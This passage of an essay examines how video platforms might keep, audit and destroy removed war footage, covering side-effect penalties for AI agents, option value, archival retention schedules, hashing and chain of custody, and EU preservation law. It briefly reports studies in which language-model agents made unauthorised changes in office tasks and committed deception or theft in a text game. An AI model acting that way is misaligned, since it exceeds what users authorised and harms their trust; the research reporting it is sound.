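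Counting states also underestimates large losses. Two videos with three states each have nine combined states. Ignoring the discount, destroying one video makes six of the nine unreachable, for a penalty of 0.67, and destroying both makes eight unreachable, for a penalty of 0.89. Each further loss adds a third as much as the one before. The penalty for destroying 700 videos, roughly the number on the three Palestinian channels that YouTube closed in 2025, would be only one and a half times the penalty for destroying one. A designer can avoid this by calculating the penalty for each file separately and adding the results.

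### Tests in larger environments and with language models

The early experiments used grid worlds, simulated rooms with a few dozen possible states. Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues said was not feasible in anything more complex. In 2020 the exact future-task method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. An approximate version averaged about one side effect per attempt on that puzzle, compared with three for an agent without a penalty.

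In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a harder test, in which an agent moves among patterns of cells that grow and die by fixed rules. They wrote that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks with billions of possible states in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), using a single automatically generated goal. The agent caused between 28 and 75 percent as many side effects as one without the penalty, and earned clearly less reward on only one task. A cruder penalty on every changed cell prevented more damage on two of the tasks where the surroundings stayed still, but usually left the agent with no reward on the task where new cells appeared at random. When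 the researchers set the weight of the attainable utility penalty too high, the agent stopped moving.

SafeLife is still a simulation in which the program can observe what it changes. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that these measures are hard to apply to advanced agents because those agents work in open-ended settings that nobody can observe completely. That objection is weaker for a video on a platform's own servers, where the company can list nearly all the relevant states.

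Nobody seems to have used relative reachability itself on a language-model agent in 2025 or 2026. The closest attempt is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which adapts the penalty from attainable utility preservation. Several weaker models score each action the agent considers, and the penalty grows as those scores differ more from the scores for a cautious default action. The system also adjusts the penalty's weight after each decision to keep violations near a chosen rate. In a text-based game with a target of 10 percent, ethical violations fell from 21.5 percent to 10.9 percent. These violations were acts such as deception and theft, not deletions. Overman and Bayati warn that their method controls an average and is less suited to very rare disasters, which the loss of a unique piece of evidence more closely resembles.

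Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, and Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, take a simpler approach and rate tool calls by how reversible they are. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most work on language models has looked for side effects only when testing a finished agent. For example, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports 2,211 runs of office tasks by 11 models. The model changed something the user had not authorised in 15.2 percent of all runs, and in 12.8 percent of those that achieved the user's goal. The test measures whether a change was authorised, not how much damage it did, so an unwanted comment on a ticket counts the same as an unwanted cancellation. Newer models have since overtaken those tested and may do better.

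*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that only changes to the tools, such as making actions reversible by default, can reduce the cost of reversing an action already taken, and that a better model or prompt cannot. A platform can make removals reversible by keeping copies, but it then has to decide which copies are worth the expense.

### The value of waiting for information

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible choices such as developing wild land. They showed that when the results of such a choice are uncertain, keeping the option open has a value of its own, which they called quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) applies the idea to digital work, including a moderator's removal of a post during a political crisis.

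Suppose a removed video has a 5 percent chance of turning out to be evidence worth 100, and is otherwise worth nothing. Keeping it for one year costs 1, and keeping it for the ten years after that costs another 9. If the platform has to choose today between keeping the video for all eleven years and destroying it, keeping it has an expected value of 5 − 10 = −5, so the platform should destroy it.

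Now suppose that the platform can wait a year and will know by then whether the video is evidence. It pays 1 for the first year. In the 5 percent of cases where the video is evidence, the platform pays 9 more and gains 100. Otherwise it destroys the file. The expected result is 0.05 × 91 − 1 = 3.55, so keeping the video for a year is better than destroying it immediately. If the platform waited but learned nothing, it would destroy the video after a year, and its result would be −1. The difference between the two results, 4.55, is the quasi-option value.

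The gain depends entirely on learning something during the year. If nobody can appeal, request the file or check it against reports of an attack in that time, keeping it costs money and produces no information. For clips removed before anyone saw them, the platform would have to do the checking itself.

Maximising expected value gives the right answer in the example above once the calculation includes the later decision. Li argues that systems built to maximise expected value undervalue the option to wait because they treat the decision as a single calculation. This is a fair criticism of a system that compares only "keep forever" and "destroy now".

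### A rule for keeping or destroying a copy

For a single retention period, the comparison comes down to a short rule. Keep a copy if

p × u × v > h + q × d

- **p** is the chance that someone will need this copy during the period and will have no other.
- **u** is the chance that they can find, open and authenticate it.
- **v** is its value to them if they can.
- **h** is the cost of storing and managing it.
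- **q** is the chance that it leaks.
- **d** is the harm a leak would do.

The following numbers are also invented and only show how the rule works. Suppose a removed war video has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being needed, a 50% chance of being usable if it is needed, and a value of $50,000 to a court or to the victims if it is usable. The expected benefit of keeping it is $2.50. Storage and management cost $0.50. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a leak that would do $20,000 of harm adds $0.20. The benefit of $2.50 exceeds the total cost of $0.70, so the platform should keep the video.

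Suppose instead that the video shows the faces of protesters the police are looking for, and that a leak would do $500,000 of harm. The expected cost of a leak rises to $5.00 and the total to $5.50, so the rule now favours destruction. It does so once the harm from a leak exceeds $200,000.

Before destroying the video, though, the platform should check whether it can make a leak less likely. If encrypting the file and storing it offline cut the chance to 1 in 500,000, the expected cost of a leak would fall to $1.00. Keeping the video would again be worthwhile if the extra security cost less than $1.00 per file.

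Unlike the penalty based on counting states, this rule separates spam from evidence. At the original costs, a copy is worth keeping if the chance that someone will need it is above roughly 1 in 36,000, and hardly any advertisements for counterfeit handbags will reach that threshold. Poor copies also fail the test. If missing records cut the chance of a usable copy from one half to one tenth, the benefit drops to $0.50, less than the $0.70 cost of keeping the file.

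The main weakness of the rule is that nobody knows these numbers well, least of all the chance of need. A mistaken decision to keep a file is usually easier to correct, because the platform can still destroy it later, which is a reason to keep doubtful cases for a short period first. Irreversibility does not always favour keeping, however, because a kept file can leak and, as Waghmare and Sufi point out, a backup cannot undo a disclosure. Leaks also tend to expose many files at once, so a custodian who wants to avoid a single very large leak should set the cost of a leak higher than the average suggests.

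### When destruction is the aim

Sometimes the purpose of a removal is to destroy the file. Each remaining copy of a child sexual abuse video can hurt the victim again if anyone sees it, and the law requires platforms to erase some kinds of material. A person who asked for the deletion of an intimate video would not be satisfied to learn that the platform had only hidden it.

The formal methods allow an irreversible action when the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues used the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A strict ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette however much anyone wanted it. In the three-state example, the system will destroy the video if doing so earns at least 0.66β more than hiding it. In the keep-or-destroy rule, a very high cost for a leak also favors destruction. Where the law or the victim's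 rights settle the matter, the platform should not run the calculation.

The system should destroy only what the task requires. Some simpler penalties measure only whether the agent can return to the baseline state, so they reach their maximum after the first irreversible act. In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way and could not fully undo the push in any direction. With the simpler penalty, it took the shorter route, which left the box permanently stuck in a corner. With the relative reachability penalty, it took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved. A moderation system with the simpler penalty could respond to an order to erase one video by deleting the whole channel, because the extra deletions would not increase the penalty. If the designer adds up a separate penalty for each file, every additional video deleted increases the total.

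## Deciding what to keep, for how long, and who may destroy it

The keep-or-destroy rule depends on how likely someone is to need a file, and no platform can estimate that carefully for each of several million removals a quarter. Government archivists have the same problem with paper and email. They decide once for each kind of record, ideally before the records exist. An office that has finished with a file usually can't destroy it on its own authority. A platform could adopt both practices without changing its classifier.

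### Deciding by class instead of by file

Appraisal is an archivist's judgement of which records are worth keeping and for how long. The ISO specification *Functional requirements for disposition of records* (2024) bases appraisal on what an organisation does, the context it works in and the risks it runs, so nobody has to read every file. The result is a retention schedule, which gives a rule for each class of record.

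The National Archives' *Disposal scheduling* (2004), guidance for British public bodies, divides each rule into a trigger, a period and an action. In the Home Office's *What to keep*, the rule for briefings on ministerial visits is "Destroy 5 years after record closed". The trigger is closing the record, which starts the five-year period. The action here is destruction, but it can also be transfer to an archive, or a review if nobody can yet judge the record's value.

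Facebook said in 2020 that its retention limits vary with the type of abuse, which suggests that it has something like a schedule. But how long platforms keep data is still generally unknown, according to New Lines Magazine's *Preserving the Ephemera of War*, and neither Meta nor X answered the magazine's questions about it.

The National Archives normally applies a rule to a whole folder and tells staff not to pick out individual documents, partly so that personal preference doesn't decide what survives. An account is the closest equivalent to a folder on a platform. In the Swedish case against Haisam Omar Sakhanh, the prosecutor used an account's announcements and their posting times to refute the defence. A platform that kept only violent clips would have destroyed those announcements.

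### Who approves the destruction

Before public records in New South Wales are destroyed, the regulator, State Records NSW, asks for two internal approvals in addition to its own legal authorisation. The manager whose unit created or controlled the records confirms that nobody needs them for legal, administrative, audit or financial reasons. A second officer, with formally delegated responsibility, then gives final approval. In Ireland, a department also needs a certificate signed by the Director of the National Archives, according to the National Archives of Ireland's *Disposal of records*. US agencies need the approval of the Archivist of the United States, who heads NARA. NARA says public comment takes about two months of the process.

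On a platform, the moderator who hides a video may also start its purge timer, without anyone else having to approve the purge. Moderators should only be able to hide videos, and a records officer outside the moderation team should approve the retention schedule and each purge. The company should not judge that officer on how much storage they free up. ISO lets private organisations write their own disposal rules, so no outside archivist would be able to refuse approval. Publishing the schedule for comment would partly make up for the lack of an outside check.

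It is harder to say how much of this a person has to do. The NHS's *Management of records when the minimum retention period is reached* forbids the automatic destruction of any record, but no one could approve six million videos one at a time. CAARA's *Ephemeral documents policy*, written for government archives in Australia and New Zealand, lets staff destroy ephemeral and duplicate material without formal authorisation. ISO also accepts a general policy for ephemeral records, but calls for a suitable person to approve the destruction of core ones. A platform could treat spam as ephemeral and film of a killing as core. The officer could then approve the destruction of such film in batches, after checking a list sorted by place and date and watching some of the clips.

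Each destruction should leave a record. State Records NSW wants at least the date, who or what carried it out, the title and dates of each record, and the authorisation for it. Under the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Code of Practice on the management of records* (2021), British public authorities must be able to explain why they no longer hold something. Some electronic systems leave a stub, a short entry that describes the destroyed record. A platform that kept a stub for every purged video could tell an investigator whether the file behind a dead link was hidden or destroyed. The stub should name the version of the schedule that applied, and the platform should keep the old versions, as ISO requires, to show that it followed its rules at the time.

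### Keeping everything, selecting, or keeping a sample

Archivists have long disagreed about whether they should choose which records to keep. Hilary Jenkinson, a British archivist whose manual appeared in 1922, thought they should keep whatever reached them, because choosing would compromise their impartiality. Theodore Schellenberg of the US National Archives thought modern governments produced so much paper that archivists had to choose. Digital storage has revived the argument, and Yeo (2019), in *Can we keep everything?*, asks whether archives could stop destroying records altogether, as many computing specialists suggest.

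One reason to keep everything is that people select according to what they value at the time. Mnemonic keeps only posts that it can verify. Its founder, Hadi Al Khatib, told New Lines Magazine that its analysts ask whether they can match a clip to satellite images, identify anyone in it, or see weapons and craters. Those questions suit a court, but the magazine noted that everyday pictures of ruined homes and hungry children, which a historian may want most, are more likely to disappear.

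The British code lists hoarding as a risk alongside loss, and The National Archives warns that a search with too many results can be as bad as one with too few. A platform that kept everything would also store intimate images and stolen personal data that could leak. Selecting what to keep seems better for a platform, provided that the only material it destroys quickly is very unlikely to matter.

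Archives sometimes keep a sample of a class they are going to destroy. If a platform kept one in 1,000 spam videos, future researchers could see what spam looked like, but the sample would save only about one in 1,000 of the war videos misfiled as spam. A sample is more useful for testing whether the class is worth keeping. With the invented costs used earlier, a copy was worth keeping if the chance that someone would need it was above about 1 in 36,000. If reviewers check n random items and find no possible evidence, they can be 95 percent confident that the share of items containing any is below about 3/n. To show that spam falls below the threshold, they would have to check about 108,000 videos and find none. At a minute each, that would take 1,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person.

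### Five states for a removed item

A platform can put several states between a visible post and a destroyed one, and give different people the authority to move a post into each:

| State | What happens to the item | Who can put it there | Who can reverse this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Only some users can see it, such as signed-in adults | Classifier or moderator | Moderator |
| Hidden | Moderators can see it, users can't | Classifier or moderator | Appeals reviewer |
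| Quarantined | It moves to a restricted store that moderators can't open | Records officer, or a timer the officer has set | Records officer |
| Held | Its purge timer stops | Legal or crisis team, or an automatic trigger | Records officer and legal team together |
| Purged | The platform erases every copy it controls | Records officer, with a second approval | Nobody |

A hold can apply to a hidden or quarantined item. Software can limit or hide a post automatically because a person can reverse either step. It can also start a hold, since an unnecessary one is only a small burden at first.

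Wikipedia has used a similar system for years. When an administrator deletes a page, readers can no longer see it, but any administrator can view and restore it. Revision deletion does the same to a single version of a page. For more sensitive material, such as private personal information, Wikipedia uses suppression, which also hides the text from ordinary administrators. Only a small group of trusted users (oversighters and stewards) and certain Wikimedia Foundation staff can then see it. Any oversighter can reverse a suppression, according to Wikipedia's *Oversight/FAQ*, and the page's history still shows that something was there.

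Neither step erases the text, so a volunteer's mistake can be corrected. An older tool removed versions irreversibly. According to a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers track their work, the tool was deprecated for that reason, although some users wanted to keep it because it left no placeholder in the history.

The system depends on few people having access. Wikipedia's information page on viewing deleted content quotes Mike Godwin, the foundation's lawyer in 2008, who warned that opening deleted pages to ordinary users would "vastly increase" legal complaints. Hidden copies also need backups. According to Wikipedia's deletion review archive, administrators can't restore pages deleted before a database crash in June 2004 because nobody had backed up the tables that held them. Once a platform backs up its hidden files, a purge has to reach the backups too, and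 the British code doesn't count a deletion as permanent until that happens.

### A schedule for a video platform

Suppose a platform removes 6,111,008 videos in a quarter, the number that YouTube removed in the first quarter of 2020, according to Human Rights Watch. Of those, 37 percent were spam or scams, 11.4 percent were violent or graphic, and 4.2 percent promoted violent extremism. The other numbers here are assumptions: an average file size of 100 megabytes, two copies of each file, and 100,000 videos a quarter that belong to the owners of hacked accounts. The retention periods are suggestions, and any period set by statute would override them.

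| Class | Clock starts | Period | At the end | Files in store | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and scams | Removal or failed appeal | 90 days | Purge all but 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 million | 0.45 PB |
| Graphic violence | Removal or failed appeal | 5 years | Review | 13.9 million | 2.8 PB |
| Extremist material | Removal or failed appeal | 5 years | Review | 5.1 million | 1.0 PB |
| Owner's videos on a hacked account | Notice to the owner | 2 years | Contact the owner again, then review | 0.8 million | 0.16 PB |

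After five years the store levels off at about 22 million files and 4.4 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), not counting holds, the spam sample or files kept longer after a review. If the platform also kept spam for five years, it would need 13 petabytes.

Hacked accounts need their own class because a hijacker may post scams on a channel that has documented a war for ten years. If the platform closes the channel for spam and applies the 90-day retention period for spam to everything on it, the owner has only those 90 days to notice before the war footage is deleted too. The platform should apply that period only to the hijacker's uploads.

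At an assumed $10 per terabyte per month, the whole store costs about $530,000 a year. Keeping both copies of one graphic video for five years costs 12 cents, while one minute of a reviewer's time at $20 an hour costs 33 cents. Leaving aside the risk of a leak, reviewing videos one at a time would cost more than keeping them for another five years, so the review should cover whole accounts or events.

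These totals leave out videos that disappear when a platform closes a channel. YouTube removed 54.2 million videos that way in the later quarter, and keeping two copies of each for 90 days would take another 10.8 petabytes, more than twice as much as everything in the table. Most of the channels were closed for spam, so a platform could save a lot of storage by keeping only one copy of channels that had posted only advertisements.

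### Stopping the timers, and starting them again

National archives sometimes suspend the destruction of records after a major event. In Australia, royal commissions (formal public inquiries) have prompted several such orders, including one after the terrorist attack at Bondi on 14 December 2025. The National Archives of Australia's *Notice of Disposal Freeze* (2026) forbids government agencies to destroy records related to the attack, antisemitism or social cohesion, even if they already had permission to destroy them. It covers social media posts, algorithms and the inputs and outputs of AI systems.

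The current notice dates from June 2026 and replaced one issued on 2 February, 50 days after the attack. By the time of the February notice, a platform that purged removed posts after 30 days unless ordered to keep them would already have destroyed any it removed on the day of the attack. The June notice added subjects such as firearms licensing and the emergency response. Ordinary retention periods therefore have to be long enough to keep material until someone realises it matters.

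A platform can avoid some of this delay by starting holds automatically. TRIAL International, which represents victims of international crimes, recommended in a 2023 comment to Meta's Oversight Board that preservation should not depend on an outside request. It wanted the policy to cover torture, enforced disappearance and extrajudicial execution even when they are not part of a larger crime. Some of these happen in countries at peace, so a list of conflict zones would not be enough. Useful triggers might include:

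- **A conflict zone.** The clip, its caption or the account's history points to a listed place.
- **Mass reporting.** Reports against an account rise suddenly. People who want footage gone may be coordinating them, and a hold stops them from getting it destroyed.
- **A citation.** A news organisation, court or human rights group has linked to the post.
- **An unreachable uploader.** The platform learns that the uploader has died or is under arrest.

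A five-year period can still run out during a war. TRIAL International pointed out that prosecutions often start several years after the crime, sometimes in another country. Under the schedule above, if a platform had removed a video of Sakhanh's 2012 killings that same year, it would have purged the video in 2017, the year a Swedish court sentenced him. For listed conflicts, the five years should start when the conflict ends. The records officer would have to decide when each conflict ended, and could review the list once a year.

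Holds can also last too long. In 2013 the National Archives of Australia told agencies to keep records about a home insulation programme for a royal commission. The commission finished in 2014 and its follow-up work ended in 2019, but the archives did not withdraw the notice until August 2025 (*Records related to the Home Insulation Program*). On a platform, a similar delay would leave private footage at risk of a leak for six unnecessary years.

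The Queensland Government's *Protection notices* lists each notice with its expiry date. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Implementing Disposition* (2009), US agencies that want to keep records past their approved date must usually get written permission and estimate how long they will need the records. They must destroy the records once the special circumstances that justified keeping them end.

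A platform should give every hold an owner, a reason and a review date. Holds should not expire automatically, because many of the held files may be past their normal retention period, and the next purge would delete them all at once. If the review date passes without a decision, the hold should stay in place and the system should alert someone more senior than the hold's owner.

### When one label decides both removal and retention

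The schedule has a serious weakness if the classifier that removes a video also chooses its retention class. Suppose the platform removes 100,000 war videos and the classifier wrongly labels 1 percent of them as spam, which has the shortest retention period. The purge destroys those 1,000 videos 90 days later unless someone appeals in time.

If a separate check before the purge caught 90 percent of the mislabelled videos, the platform would lose 100 instead of 1,000. The check would catch far fewer if it used the same model or training data, since it would probably make the same mistakes. It should rely on other information, such as where and when the uploader filmed the clip, what else is on the account, and whether anyone has linked to it. It should run just before the purge, because by then the platform may know about an attack that nobody had reported when it removed the video. State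 Records NSW similarly tells agencies to recheck an old classification before destroying a record if circumstances have changed.

Another ISO rule is to keep records that fall into more than one class for the longest period that applies. A platform can use this rule whenever its classifier is unsure. Suppose a clip scores 0.90 for spam and 0.08 for graphic violence. The spam score may be enough to hide the clip, but if the platform applies the longer period to anything that scores above 0.05 for violence, it will keep the clip for five years. The threshold for retention can be much lower than the one for removal, because keeping an unneeded file usually costs a few cents.

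## Making a copy that a court or historian can use

When the ICC tried Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia leader, the judges refused to admit one video because the prosecution could not give the date and time of filming. Bienfait (2025), in *Lessons from and for Syria*, uses the ruling to show what courts want from digital evidence. An earlier tribunal said that evidence is authentic if it "is what it professes to be in origin or authorship".

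A platform could keep a removed video for five years and still leave investigators unable to date it or identify its source. Much of the evidence for both is in server records, which the platform may delete sooner than the video. In 2020, Twitter's privacy policy limited the retention of log data to 18 months, according to Human Rights Watch.

### What to save with the file

| What to save | Question it answers | What is lost without it |
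|---|---|---|
| Original upload, before the platform compresses it | Where and when did someone film it, and has anyone altered it? | Embedded time, location and camera model, and fine detail such as a badge or street sign |
| Upload time, from the server's clock | When did the event happen, at the latest? | A firm limit on the date, and the order of related posts |
| Account and device data | Who posted it? | The link to a suspect or military unit, and a way to find the witness |
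| Caption, comments and links | What did people at the time think it showed? | Names, places and corrections from people who were there |
| Rule and model version behind the removal | Why did the platform remove it? | A way to find everything that a faulty rule or model removed |
| Classifier score and threshold | How close was the decision? | A way to study which borderline material the system hid |

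The original upload matters because platforms usually re-encode video so it plays smoothly. The embedded data then describes the new file, according to the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a guide for investigators by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Practice varies between services and even within one. Bellingcat's *How to Archive Telegram Content to Document Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022) reports that an image sent on Telegram as a file attachment keeps all its original metadata.

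Investigators can sometimes manage without embedded data if the picture is clear enough. In 2015 a Houthi-linked channel posted a silent video of a cluster bomb attack in Yemen. Human Rights Watch found the village by matching landmarks in the video to satellite images. It identified the American-made weapon partly from the shape of its parachutes, which heavy compression could have blurred along with the landmarks.

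Account data can matter as much as the picture. Two investigators told Human Rights Watch that their work required the company's data on the user as well as the saved post. In 2019, a Dutch court convicted a man of a war crime for posing next to a corpse in Syria and posting the photograph on Facebook. Proving that someone posted a photograph means showing who controlled the account.

The platform should hide a post first and copy these records immediately afterwards, so that preservation never delays a removal. It can't wait long, because commenters may delete their comments and the uploader may close the account. If the platform blocks a clip during upload, it has to save the file before rejecting it.

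### From capture to access log

The copying itself takes eight steps:

1. Copy the original file and its records into a separate store, under one identification number.
2. Compute a cryptographic hash of the file. Put this hash and the records into one document and hash that too, so that a change to the upload time is as easy to detect as a change to the video.
3. Send the document's hash to an outside timestamping authority. The authority adds the time, signs the result and sends it back, without ever seeing the video. An employee who alters a file can also replace the hash stored next to it, but can't obtain a new signature with last year's date.
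4. Sign the document and its timestamp with the platform's own digital key, to show which system made the copy.
5. Put everything in write-once storage, which refuses to change or delete a file before a set date. Encrypt each file with its own key and keep the keys elsewhere. If the platform has to purge a file early, it can destroy the key, which makes every copy unreadable.
6. Duplicate the files. OHCHR repeats the usual advice to keep at least three copies on at least two types of storage, one of them in a different place. For the store of 22 million videos described earlier, a third copy would raise the annual cost from about $530,000 to $790,000.
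7. Recompute the hashes regularly and compare them with the originals. Checking one full set of 22 million files every year means about 60,000 a day. If a copy has decayed, replace it from a good one and record the repair.
8. Log everyone who opens a file, when, why and what they did with it.

The log and the earlier records make up the chain of custody. The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* defines this as an account of where an item has been from collection to trial, who handled it and for what purpose. Judges give more weight to an item with an unbroken chain, but a court may still admit one with a gap, so a missing log entry is a poor reason to delete a file.

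Hashes also become less reliable over time. Cryptographers thought it infeasible to find two different files with the same MD5 hash until a team produced a pair. A custodian who plans to keep files for decades should compute new hashes with a stronger method, and have them timestamped, before the old method fails.

### What a hash can and cannot do

Re-encoding the airstrike clip at a slightly lower quality changes its cryptographic hash completely. A perceptual hash describes roughly what the picture looks like, so it usually changes little or not at all.

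A very simple perceptual hash divides a frame into nine squares and measures the brightness of each from 0 to 255. It writes 1 for every square brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. With invented values:

| | Original | Re-encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 200, 180, 40, 190, 60, 50, 30, 45, 170 | 197, 183, 42, 188, 63, 49, 33, 44, 168 |
| Average | 107 | 107 |
| Perceptual hash | 110100001 | 110100001 |
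| Start of cryptographic hash | 7c1e90b4 | e25fa61d |

Real perceptual hashing systems use more bits and accept a near match. The cryptographic hash proves that a stored file has not changed. The perceptual hash helps an investigator who has found an edited copy online locate the original in the platform's store.

Neither kind of hash can be used to rebuild the video. A 100-megabyte file contains 800 million bits, while a hash made with SHA-256, a common cryptographic algorithm, contains 256. The nine-bit hash above records only which parts of one frame were brighter than average. A platform that keeps the cryptographic hash but deletes the file can later confirm that someone else's copy is identical, if one exists.

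The platform should also keep the hashes of the compressed versions it showed to viewers. Outside archives can download only those versions, so a hash of the original upload would not match their copies. The hashes of the compressed versions may also fail to match if a download tool repackages the sound and picture. In that case, the perceptual hash is the better way to link an archive's copy to the platform's.

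### How investigators save pages from outside

Two European police officers who investigate war crimes told Human Rights Watch that they copy everything they come across online. Their system downloads the page, timestamps the download, and adds a cryptographic hash and a digital signature. The result shows who made the copy, when and where. If an item looks important, the officers also ask the platform to preserve the post and the data attached to it.

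Mnemonic works on a much larger scale. It downloads and screenshots each page, converts the media to a standard format while keeping the original, and computes two cryptographic hashes. An outside company supplies the timestamp. Mnemonic also adds context and makes the collection searchable, according to Exposing the Invisible's *Investigating Visual Media Conflict and Power*. In *Open-Source Justice*, Niezen calls the result of such work "hyper-authenticated information" because the checks go beyond what journalism normally requires.

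Smaller groups can use the free tool described in Bellingcat's *Auto Archiver*. A researcher pastes links into a spreadsheet. For each link, the tool uses a module written for that platform, downloads the media and text, takes a screenshot and computes a SHA-256 hash. It then saves the files to a chosen disk or cloud service and records the result in the spreadsheet. It can also save the page in a web archive format that preserves scripts and interactive elements. The current module list, in Bellingcat's *How-To Guides*, includes a perceptual hash alongside the cryptographic one.

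According to Bellingcat's *Timestamping Enricher*, the tool timestamps many files at once by putting their hashes into one text file and having several authorities stamp it. A platform could do the same. If it removed 6.1 million videos a quarter, the figure used earlier, and had a file stamped every minute, each file would cover about 47 videos.

The tool can fail in ways that are easy to miss. If a platform requires a login or changes its page design, the tool may fall back on a snapshot from the Wayback Machine, which often lacks the video. Bellingcat advises users to check that important files were saved and to treat every capture as unverified until they have confirmed the place and time.

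OHCHR sets a minimum of three items for evidence in court: the web address, the page's source code, and a full-page screenshot with the date and time. It recommends adding the media files, their metadata, the surrounding comments, a hash, and details of who collected the material and on which machine. An outsider who does all of this well still lacks the original upload and the account records, which only the platform has.

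### Keeping the copy usable for decades

An intact file is useless if nobody can find it, open it or tell what it is. OHCHR lists six properties an archive must protect. Authenticity means the item has not changed since collection, or the archive has documented every change. Availability means the item still exists and the archive has the legal right to use it. Identity means the item has a unique reference, and persistence means its bits are intact. Renderability means some current device can play the file, and understandability means its intended users can make sense of it.

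OHCHR protects the original by distinguishing an evidentiary copy, which nobody alters, from working copies for analysis. Investigators translate, enhance or convert only the working copies, and document what they did. Storage also needs regular attention because disks decay and formats fall out of use.

Archives have a general model for organising this work, the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), which a committee of space agencies developed to preserve mission data. Dublin Core's *Open Archival Information System* explains that the model divides an archive's work into six functions: ingest, storage, data management, administration, preservation planning and access. Information moves through these functions in packages. On a platform, the moderation system would send the archive a submission package containing the removed video and its records. The archive would check it and build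 an archival package for storage. If an investigator's request succeeded, the archive would prepare a dissemination package, which might be a blurred working copy or the full original.

The archival package has to include what OAIS calls preservation description information. InterPARES Trust lists its categories as provenance, reference, fixity, context and access rights. Fixity is evidence that the file hasn't changed, usually a hash. The package also needs enough explanation for its users to understand the contents. A historian in 2050 won't be able to interpret a classifier score of 0.93 unless the archive has kept the model's name, the rule it applied and the threshold.

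OAIS doesn't prescribe any software, and it is relevant even to files a platform plans to purge. The current edition of the standard, ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025), warns that organisations which think they are holding information temporarily often find that some of it needs long-term preservation. A legal hold can create that need for a file with a 90-day timer.

### Courts and generated video

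Courts have no single checklist for digital evidence. According to Bienfait, a police officer in the Netherlands has to sign a statement describing how investigators collected and preserved the evidence. In a Swedish case in Örebro, the national forensic centre examined images from Facebook and concluded that nobody had manipulated them. The ICC relied on independent experts for the Facebook videos in the al-Werfalli case, and used satellite images to confirm locations in the Ahmad al-Mahdi case.

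Digital evidence continues to reach court. In May 2025 a Paris court convicted Majdi N., a former spokesman for a Syrian armed group, of complicity in conscripting minors, among other crimes. A lawyer for the victims had questioned him about a 2015 video of children making weapons for the group.

AI-generated video has made it harder to trust where footage came from. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, an AI-generated video appeared that claimed to show underground cells in Saydnaya prison. Bienfait expects prosecutors to hesitate over footage without metadata, and notes that defence lawyers now challenge digital evidence more often. In one ICC case, the defence suggested that Facebook material was "fake news". Bienfait works for eyeWitness to Atrocities, whose app records the time and place of filming and sends footage to a secure server, so the organisation has an interest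 in stricter standards. But other bodies have reached similar views. The 2025 OAIS standard recommends documenting provenance partly because information is easy to fake. Starling Lab's *Preserving History in the Age of AI* describes the opposite danger, the "Liar's Dividend", in which people dismiss genuine pictures as AI-generated.

A hash can't show that a video is genuine, because a fake has a hash too. An old timestamp can help a great deal. If an outside authority stamped a video's hash in 2015, the video predates any generator released in 2025. For footage uploaded now, a timestamp excludes only later tampering, so the court has to rely on other evidence, such as the camera's data, the account's history, and clips of the same event from people who don't know each other. A platform makes all three more likely to be available by keeping original files and whole accounts. If a camera or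 app signed the file during filming, re-encoding would normally break the signature, which is another reason to save the original.

### Protecting the people shown and the people who watch

Keeping the uploader's name, device and location with a video makes the copy more credible and useful to a court, but also much more harmful if it leaks, because it can endanger whoever filmed it. The platform should encrypt the identity data separately and give most researchers access only to the footage. A privacy violation can also affect the case, since it is one of the few grounds on which ICC judges may exclude evidence, according to OHCHR.

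People in the footage need protection as well. In *A Response to Meta's Request for Comment on Armenian Prisoner of War*, the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre (SJAC) considered a video of captured soldiers. The laws of war protect prisoners from public curiosity, but a video may be the only way for a family to learn what happened to a relative. SJAC suggested showing the public a version with the victims' faces hidden and the perpetrators' faces visible. The Red Cross and groups that search for missing people could receive the original. A platform can do this by blurring a working copy and leaving the evidentiary copy unchanged.

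Someone eventually has to watch the footage, and repeated exposure can cause secondary trauma. OHCHR recommends turning off the sound at first viewing, using a small window, covering the graphic part of the picture when studying the background, and warning colleagues before sharing a clip. It also advises people to work in pairs and avoid working late at night. Mnemonic's staff also mute videos when they don't need the sound, and concentrate on details such as street signs.

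A platform can build some protections for reviewers into its archive. Files could open muted and blurred, with a warning based on the classifier's label. The perceptual hash can group near-identical copies, so that a reviewer has to watch the same killing only once.

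## What the law requires platforms to keep, disclose and erase

A platform may break the law by keeping a copy of a removed video or by giving it to an investigator. The same video can be subject to three kinds of law at once. Some laws require platforms to preserve certain kinds of removed material, usually for a year or less. United States law restricts who can receive users' communications, and European Union law requires companies to erase personal data they no longer need.

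### Terrorist content in the European Union

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), national authorities can order a platform to take down terrorist content within one hour. The platform can comply by disabling access throughout the EU, so it doesn't have to delete the content. If the order comes from outside the platform's home country, the platform must be able to restore the content, because authorities in the home country have 72 hours to reject an order that seriously violates the regulation or fundamental rights.

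Article 6 then requires the platform to preserve the item for six months, along with related data that would otherwise disappear with it, such as the uploader's identity, login times and IP address. The platform may use this material only to handle complaints and legal challenges to the removal, and to help authorities prevent, investigate and prosecute terrorist offences.

An authority or court can extend the six-month preservation period, but only for a pending legal challenge to the removal. A prosecutor who needs more time has to obtain a copy through ordinary criminal procedure before the period ends. The extension covers only the removed content, so a platform could delete the account records while a court is still deciding whether to restore that content.

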